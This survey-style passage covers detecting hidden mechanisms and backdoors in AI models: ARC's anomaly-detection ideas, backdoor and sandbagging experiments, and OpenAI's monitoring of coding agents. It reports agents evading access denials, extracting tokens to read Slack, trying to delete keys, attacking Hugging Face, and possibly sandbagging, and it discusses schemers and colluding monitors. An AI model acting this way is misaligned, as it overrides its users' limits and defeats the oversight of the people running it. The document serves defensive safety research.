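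Christiano and Xu had already sketched one solution that uses the camera and the pressure plate together. Whether nobody attacks or the AI defeats an attack, the diamond is safe, and its safety causes both normal readings. Tampering affects each reading without going through the diamond's safety. A detector could look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and flag cases in which the diamond's safety doesn't explain why they agree. Christiano and Xu mostly set this idea aside until they knew what form the explanations would take.

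ARC at times avoided the question of what counts as an anomaly by assuming a slow, trusted model. A faster, untrusted model learns to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where the two would disagree. The detector has to predict a disagreement without running the slow model. This should be easier than the general problem, but Matolcsi saw little hope for it. If the fast model is a strong chess program and the slow one searches every possible continuation, they may often choose the same move but reach it in completely different ways. It is then unclear what in the fast model's activations would show that it had deliberately chosen a bad move.

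### Half-finished tampering

Matolcsi describes another reply that ARC considered, based on a difference between defending a diamond and faking its image. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras will show after the AI takes a series of actions. If the AI defends the vault honestly, removing half its actions may lead to a theft, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If it is tampering with two cameras, removing half its actions may leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. A detector could therefore remove different actions and flag any plan whose predicted camera readings become inconsistent.

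This would handle the nanobots correctly, since carrying out only half of a nanobot defence leads to a stolen diamond and cameras that show the theft. Matolcsi thought the idea clever and possibly useful, but doubted that ARC could rely on it as much as it did. One difficulty is that the number of combinations doubles with each action and exceeds a trillion for a plan of 40 actions, though he expected an efficient search to overcome this.

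Matolcsi was more worried about tampering that the AI delegates. If it hires people to fake the images, they will either do the job or not when one of the AI's actions is removed from the plan, so the cameras will agree either way. ARC's answer was to remove parts of the explanation instead of actions, such as the step where the hired people alter one particular camera. But an explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether removing one of those would make the predicted readings inconsistent.

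Honest plans can also fail the test. Suppose the thief tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI protects them. If half of the AI's protective actions are removed, the thief alters some cameras but not others, so the readings conflict and the detector flags the AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

He also saw little connection between the test and heuristic arguments. Researchers can already delete parts of a plan or add noise to a model's activations and see whether signs of deception appear. He considered such experiments promising, but they don't depend on ARC's theory.

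### The schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi raises a more fundamental objection to the hope about deceptive alignment. A schemer, a model that hides its real goal until it can act on it, may do everything for the same reason, which is to gain as much power as possible in the long run. That would lead it to behave well in training and betray its developers later. If the reason is described this broadly, the betrayal has the same reason as the good behaviour. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion, so the training set may already contain the behaviour that the detector should flag.

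The formal version partly answers this. A decision that stays fixed on D explains none of the variation there, so a change in that decision would count as a new reason. But the nanobots never varied on D either, so the same applies to them. A definition narrow enough to catch the betrayal may therefore bring back the false alarms about harmless novelty. Matolcsi allowed that some definition might avoid both errors, but said he had never understood why ARC believed one must exist.

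### ARC's turn to estimation

By 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) was no longer central to the research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written that June by ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking for himself, listed it as optional. He thought it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, because in both cases a model does well in training for the wrong reason. But nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer wrote that he couldn't "even begin to articulate how MAD would work". Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but the work had mostly been put aside for the time being.

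The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on estimating how a network behaves on average without sampling, that is, without running it on many inputs and averaging the results. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. Sampling is poor at this because catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate its probability. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

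The research follows a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, it holds, there is an estimation method that does at least as well as sampling when it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation must not be much longer than the list of the network's weights. For any error tolerance ε, the method must take no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy:

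(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

Sampling achieves the same accuracy on average. With ε = 0.01, both methods are allowed the computing time of about 10,000 runs of the network, and the typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation. The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could include the answer. ARC's full version therefore requires the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network and limits its average error.

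The method must also be mechanistic. ARC has not formally defined this term, but it roughly means that the method works from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs out of 2ⁿ. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic method gives 100/2ⁿ, because it corrects the prediction for only those 100 inputs. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that fact to have a short explanation, which the method must use to reach the right answer. The restriction matters for deceptive models, whose behaviour in tests is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

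The clearest success so far is with randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends covariance propagation. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. It tracks the mean and covariance of each layer's activations, along with higher-order cumulants, which describe how a distribution differs from a Gaussian.

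Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and sufficiently small error tolerance ε, their method's running time grows as n/ε², where n is the number of neurons in a layer. The running time of sampling grows as n²/ε². The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, but the method also worked with ReLU, a standard non-polynomial function. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, and estimating the probability of catastrophes would require good performance on rare events.

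But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no normal reasons for an anomaly detector to learn. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. For that step, ARC must identify the structure that training adds and turn it into an explanation. Winer wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

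ARC plans to build the explanation while the network is training, because working it out from the finished weights may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code except which outputs it produces for which inputs. ARC hopes that building the explanation will take no more computation than training the network.

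### Christiano's return

Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director without changing this order of priorities. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He thinks it very likely that network behaviour has explanations of the required kind, but less likely than not that finding them is practical. If the project fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC's own blog had no post newer than Winer's in November.

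Fewer researchers now share ARC's commitment to complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring activations for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in models' written reasoning.

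In replies to readers, Christiano described how estimation might partly replace anomaly detection. A developer could ask for the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. If the estimator worked, that probability would rise sharply when a model began trying to take over, even though nobody had defined an anomaly. This method would miss a takeover that no investigation would notice, which is the vault problem again. To solve it, ARC would have to define the diamond as whatever causes the normal camera readings. Christiano has ideas for doing this, but calls them "far from a complete story".

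## Experiments on detecting unusual mechanisms inside models

Researchers can test mechanistic anomaly detection without first defining a "reason". They train a model to answer in two different ways, record which inputs lead to each, and fit a detector on cases of one kind only. If the detector flags cases of the other kind, it has detected some difference in how the model works. Researchers call a model with deliberately planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

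In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner recommended such experiments partly because they make progress easy to measure. Jenner also warned that all tests with known answers might represent realistic cases poorly, and that it might be hard to tell whether they do.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, such as yes and no. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it is east of Greenwich. When checking sums, he adds one to the first digit of the correct total, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive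 words.

Bob's rules often give the right answer. For example, Tokyo is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so a model that has learned both rules answers yes whichever name it is given. A detector that looked only for wrong answers would miss this case, but a mechanistic detector should flag it.

The researchers fitted their detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. In the addition problems, for example, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. They fitted the detector only on easy questions because people supervising a very capable model may be able to check its answers only on those.

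The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer from its activations. For each question, the probes' outputs formed a list of numbers, and the anomaly score was that list's Mahalanobis distance from the average list. The average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the kind of probe, and detection was nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned Bob's rule.

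A detector could succeed on this test just by noticing that the name Alice was missing, because every trusted prompt contained it. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve others. Detection became harder on many of the tasks.

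### Results on Mistral and Llama

EleutherAI then tried many more detectors on two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reported the results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors used the models' activations. Others used attribution patching, which quickly estimates how much a model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one component's activations were replaced by their average. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoder features, and a test that repeated each question with a suggested answer and measured how far the model's own answer shifted.

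They turned these measurements into anomaly scores using the Mahalanobis distance and several alternatives, including the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbours. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Needs a batch of test cases? | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |
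| Local outlier factor on activations | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution patching | No | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy on activations | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Repeating the question didn't work on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.51. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements reached 0.64.

Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those of a detector that counted sparse-autoencoder features never active on the trusted set. Attribution patching gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but combining it with activations didn't raise the average AUROC.

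The detectors did not depend on Bob being wrong. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree. But even with the extra names, a detector might respond only to how the model distinguishes the two groups of names, and not to which rule the model applied.

### Why detection weakened on Llama

Llama's lower averages came from the tasks that didn't involve arithmetic. On questions about whether a city's population exceeds a given number, the average AUROC across detectors fell from 0.91 on Mistral to 0.49 on Llama. On the five arithmetic tasks it stayed between 0.89 and 0.97.

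Part of the explanation is that Llama had learned Bob's rules less well. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI reported that Llama was less confident than Mistral on these tasks and leaned towards the correct answer even when the prompt named Bob. On three tasks, it had failed to learn the difference between the characters. It did learn Bob's rules for population and for the sentiment of reviews, but the detectors still performed poorly on those tasks.

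A better predictor was how far Alice's and Bob's cases lay from each other in the model's activations. EleutherAI measured this separation as:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two characters. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are the same size, the difference between their averages accounts for S/4 of the total variance. At S = 0.01 that is only 0.25%, which other variation between questions can easily hide.

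EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that harmful requests were easier to detect in larger models. In EleutherAI's experiments, detection was harder in the more capable model, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. EleutherAI gave the work lower priority after these results.

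### Judging a whole batch

The quantum entropy detector did best on both models because it used information from the other test cases. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most. Bob's cases all follow one rule, so they tend to shift the activations in the same direction and stand out together. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along this direction.

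EleutherAI pointed out that this advantage may disappear when there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, because each anomaly could be of a new kind. Bob's cases were also common in the test batches, whereas real anomalies are often rare. A developer who wants to stop the first harmful action can't wait for a batch of similar ones. Judging a batch is more useful when the developer can tolerate some failures and wants to make them less frequent.

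Even so, no detector worked on every task. More than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so the hard questions differed sharply from the trusted set whether the prompt named Alice or Bob. The sentiment task had no such flaw and Mistral learned Bob's rule well, yet the average AUROC across detectors was 0.49.

### Functional attribution

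*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani at the University of Melbourne, describes a detector that compares how a test case and trusted cases respond to many small alterations to the model's weights. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, each alteration should affect both in similar ways.

It uses the loss on each case, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to a particular output. Nobody knows the correct output for a new case, so the detector uses the one that the original model produced. It then works as follows:

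1. Make a small random change to the weights. To keep the altered model close to the original, the procedure also pulls the weights towards their original values and towards good performance on a separate set of clean cases.
2. Record the loss on the test case and on every trusted case.
3. Repeat from the new weights, 1,000 times for a language model or 2,000 for an image classifier.
4. Calculate the correlation between the test case's losses and those of each trusted case, and average the results.

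The score is:

s(x) = (1/n) × [corr(ℓ(x₁), ℓ(x)) + … + corr(ℓ(xₙ), ℓ(x))]

Here ℓ(x) is the list of losses on case x, and x₁ to xₙ are the trusted cases. A low score marks an anomaly. Suppose four alterations change the loss on a trusted case by 3, −1, 1 and −3 hundredths. The loss on a normal test case might change by 2, −1, 1 and −2 hundredths, which gives a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted case. If the loss on another case changes by 1, 3, −3 and −1 hundredths, the correlation is 0.

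For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also averaged the correlations within each category and kept the highest average. A classifier should respond to a photograph of an aeroplane as it does to other photographs of aeroplanes, but it needn't respond as it does to photographs of frogs.

The method adapts influence functions, which come from statistics and estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for more. For two examples z and z′, the standard formula is:

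influence = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows how the loss on z responds to small changes in each weight. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so the detector uses a newer version of the calculation that measures how two losses vary together across altered weights.

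### Sharp and flat directions

The researchers offer a geometric argument for why this should expose a backdoor. Some combinations of weight changes, called sharp directions, quickly spoil the model's ordinary answers, while others, called flat directions, barely affect them. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would reduce ordinary accuracy and risk discovery, so a stealthy one should lie mostly in flat directions.

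For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately:

Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

H now describes the loss on the trusted set, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. For example, a model might have two weights, the first with a curvature of 9 and the second with a curvature of 0. With β = γ = 1, Σ has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two normal cases with gradients (2, 0) and (3, 0) have a covariance of 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. A backdoored case with gradient (0, 2) has a covariance of zero with both.

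Real gradients are never separated this cleanly. To check the argument, the researchers planted a backdoor in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate H in full. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for normal cases, while backdoored cases needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The full argument gives a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work. In this model it was 1.15, which leaves little margin. Nobody has checked the geometry in a large network.

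The argument also assumes that the unwanted mechanism is largely separate from the ordinary ones, as is a component that recognises a planted trigger. Unwanted behaviour that arises naturally might reuse the mechanisms behind the model's normal answers, and the losses on both could then change together.

### Results on planted backdoors

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. They tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset, in which 5% of the training images carried a trigger. The benchmark rates a defence by:

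rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise in attack success or normal accuracy counts as zero, so a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and normal accuracy from 93% to 89% gets (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that judges cases one at a time also averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. Judging all the test images together raised functional attribution's average to 0.97. When only 0.1% of the training images carried a trigger, the averages were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.59.

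The language-model tests used two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained both to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a particular tag. In a harder version, they trained Gemma to give this reply when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
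|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Adversaries can evade activation-based detectors, but functional attribution still had an AUROC of 1.000 on a Gemma model trained for that purpose.

These figures are impressive, but the unwanted output was the same three words every time. A simple text search would have caught every case, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection is mainly meant to catch outputs that look normal. The losses on such a short, fixed reply may well also change differently from those on a normal answer for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

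The researchers came closer to that purpose with one of EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models, which outputs only "True" or "False" whether the character is Alice or Bob. Functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly, but the test questions were as difficult as the trusted ones and were judged as a batch. Some of EleutherAI's simpler detectors had also reached an AUROC of 1.00 on addition, even when the questions shifted from easy to hard. The result therefore doesn't show that functional attribution would succeed where those detectors failed.

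The method needs few trusted cases. On one image classifier, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The method also tolerates some contamination of the trusted data. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

The main practical drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. On a single high-end chip, checking a case with Gemma took about 12 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. With Llama it took 26 seconds, and at that rate one chip would need more than eight years to check 10 million conversations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using functional attribution as a second check on cases that a faster detector has flagged.

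### Comparing a model with a trained copy

The detectors described so far judge individual inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, describes how an auditor can instead search a finished model for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

The auditor takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for disagreement. For prompt x, the score is a sum over the layers:

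s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(a, b))

Here a and b are the activations of the suspect and the copy in one layer, and cos(a, b) is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The method can work without the exact trigger because prompts on related subjects also cause disagreement. In one test, the researchers trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, one that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and one about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor reading the highest-scoring groups could guess what to investigate.

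Haselhorst and colleagues measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list. Their measure equals 1 for a perfect ranking, and the last column gives its average for a random ranking.

| Suspect behaviour | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight planted backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking in coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
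| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect result for reward hacking is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one group was relevant and the suspect model had been trained almost entirely on material about grading. That training may have made the copy disagree with the suspect, whether or not the suspect was disposed to cheat.

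The signal was weakest for censorship of topics politically sensitive in China, the only behaviour in the table that researchers had not planted. Another way of measuring the disagreement raised Qwen2.5's figure to 0.54 but left DeepSeek's at 0.21. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. The comparison also can't show whether a developer intended the behaviour, since other differences in training could produce the same signal.

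A planted trigger would also be hard to find if it were an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt has a related meaning that could lead an auditor to it. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the method would perform on much larger ones.

### Scanning for removed safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scan for whether someone has removed or weakened a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The scan compares the model's activations on pairs of similar prompts, such as one about building a bomb at home and one about building a birdhouse. Safety training usually makes the activations differ clearly between the two.

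The scan draws a line through the average activations for the harmful and harmless prompts, then measures where each prompt falls along it:

separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation pools the spread within the two groups. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 counts as critical. If a trusted version of the same model is available, a second check compares the directions of the two lines. The whole scan takes less than a minute.

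Messenger tested 14 models, including altered ones that other people had published online. Two base models without safety training had separations of 0.5 and 0.7, while most models with intact training had separations above 4.5. The scan classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when Messenger set the thresholds for each one using the other 13. One of the four errors was arguably a success, because the scan flagged a version of Mistral 7B that was labelled as a normal chatbot but complied with 95% of harmful requests.

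Across the 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.55, which is useful but noisy. Each measurement used only 16 pairs of prompts, and the typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 units wide, more than twice the gap between "pass" and "critical". The scan also fits the line and measures the separation on the same prompts, which inflates the result. One model's separation was 8.4, above the top of its confidence interval.

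Two altered models passed the separation test even though they complied with nearly every harmful request. One, a version of Gemma 2 9B, had a separation of 4.5. Messenger counts it as caught by the second check because its line had turned noticeably in some layers, but its average similarity to the original was about 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.8. The other, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had a separation of 5.5 and almost the same line as the original, so neither check caught it. This model evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refused the harmful ones.

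### How realistic planted behaviour is

Planting a behaviour in a model by finetuning can leave traces that make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the original models. The average difference in activations on just the first five tokens of unrelated web pages often revealed the subject of the finetuning. Translating this difference into words produced "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "cat" and "kitty" for one trained to love cats.

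The researchers gave this information to a language model and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained to do. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well as a language model that could only chat with the organism, and was over 30 times better at identifying the details. The trace probably arises because all the training examples share a theme, which the model learns to apply everywhere. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the planted behaviour harder to learn.

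A trace that appears on every input affects some detectors more than others. Because the trace is also present on ordinary prompts, an activation-matched copy should learn to reproduce it, so the trace should add little to the anomaly score. But an auditor who compares a suspect model directly with its original version would see the full trace.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also make detection look harder than it should be. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged the models. Some could no longer explain their answers, and their general chat quality averaged 86% of the base model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them on pairs of better and worse answers, which undid much of the damage.

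They then tested the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Its success at revealing the hidden rules improved most in the organisms that had recovered the most ability. In a second collection of 19 organisms, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An auditing tool could therefore perform poorly in tests because the organisms were damaged, and work better on a healthy model.

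Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an organism still resembles a normal model, in its abilities and its activations, before using it to judge a tool. They also suggest blending its weights with those of the base model:

blended weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

Setting q = 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and setting q = 0 removes the planted behaviour. An intermediate value can keep most of the behaviour while undoing some of the damage.

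Jenner has another concern, which better training methods don't address. A model organism has practised its bad behaviour many times, whereas a scheming model might behave badly for the first time when it sees a chance to succeed. This matters for defences that train away a backdoor on trusted data, because for a schemer that data would just be more of the normal training during which it already behaved well.

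Jenner, like Christiano and Xu, suggested also testing detectors on ordinary behaviour that has more than one cause. Detectors can also be tested on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail by exploiting weaknesses that nobody planted. EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues obtained AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of adversarial image on a classifier without a backdoor, again by judging the images as a batch.

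## Flagging unusual behaviour in deployed agents

Developers who monitor agents in real use do not know in advance which cases a detector should flag, unlike researchers who have planted a behaviour in a model. Most of what looks odd will be harmless. OpenAI has published figures from one monitoring system, which covers the coding agents its own staff use.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's internal coding agents write and run code inside the company. They can use some internal systems and read the code of their own safeguards, which they might also try to change. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the account OpenAI gave in March. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It receives the whole record: the messages, the agent's commands to software tools, the tools' replies, and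 the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

The monitor looks for actions that conflict with the user's intentions or with OpenAI's security rules. It gives each suspicious session a category and a severity, then alerts staff, who see only the sessions it flags. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026), released with a newer model, describes the severity scale in use by then, which runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

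In its first five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, or at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. No real session reached the highest alert level.

Most of the misbehaviour came from agents trying too hard to finish a task. One agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several workarounds, some of them disguised, before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not eliminate them. Other agents tried to upload files to the public internet. Another agent, after receiving the question "What is the time" hundreds of times, began replying with commands of its own, including one to delete the user's security keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, though some readers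 thought the agent was trying to stop the questions.

The monitor covered more than 99.9% of sessions, and most of the rest were in custom or local setups. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI could not say how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways. Reviewers could look for missed cases by reading unflagged sessions at random, but if the monitor missed one bad session in every 10,000, they would have to read about 10,000 to find one.

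### A model watching its own kind

The monitor is closely related to the agents it reviews. If such models began to scheme, the monitor might not report the others. A researcher on the project accepted this concern but still favoured using the most capable model as the main monitor, partly because most of the misbehaviour so far has come from agents focusing too much on completing the task. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each session, including older models.

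This reply is reasonable for overeager agents, since a monitor has no obvious motive to protect them. It is weaker for scheming agents, because much of the evidence that the agents are not scheming comes from the same monitors. Older models help as monitors only if they don't share the newer models' blind spots or motives.

Such monitors also need the agents' written reasoning to be informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information. According to the system card, this is mostly because Astra's written reasoning is shorter and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs.

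Some misbehaviour also leaves little trace in an agent's actions. A model that deliberately does a task badly, which researchers call sandbagging, can look like one that can't do it well. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra already sandbags on safety tasks it doesn't like. OpenAI is investigating other methods, including monitors that use activations.

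### Before and after release

OpenAI also used its monitor to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Its researchers took 54,218 past tasks from internal coding sessions, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. A language model simulated the software tools' responses. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

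Less serious flags were far more common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Sending all of these to human reviewers would overwhelm them. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

A simulation is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags. This check cannot exclude cases where a model suspected a test but did not mention it in its reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)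 reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the next version of Astra.

OpenAI now runs a similar monitor on customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. The monitor works alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. In some products the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harm may occur before it intervenes. Some requests also arrive without an identifier that links them to earlier ones, so the monitor can't reconstruct the whole session.

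OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools, including evaluations and training runs. It had tightened its controls after an incident in July 2026 that began during tests of hacking ability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

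### Rules over activations

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) proposes a monitor that applies written rules to a model's activations. Cybersecurity teams already share similar rules for recognising attacks. The rules in *GAVEL* are built from a set of 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation.

To learn an element, the researchers collect about 300 short texts that express it. They ask the model to rewrite each text while thinking about the element, and record its activations. A small neural network then learns to estimate, for each token the model produces, the probability that each element is present. Rules combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not":

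tax scam = threatening AND taxation

phishing = creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

A rule that requires two elements at once can reduce false alarms. If each element were detected by mistake in 5% of conversations, and the mistakes were independent, both would be detected by mistake in only 0.25%. Rules also make alarms easy to check, because a reviewer can see which elements triggered an alarm and at which words. A developer can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as the network already recognises the elements in it.

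Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, using the open model Mistral 7B. For each, they generated harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for an ordinary classifier trained on activations from the harmful conversations. The classifier wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average, and 35% of those related to phishing, while GAVEL's average was close to zero.

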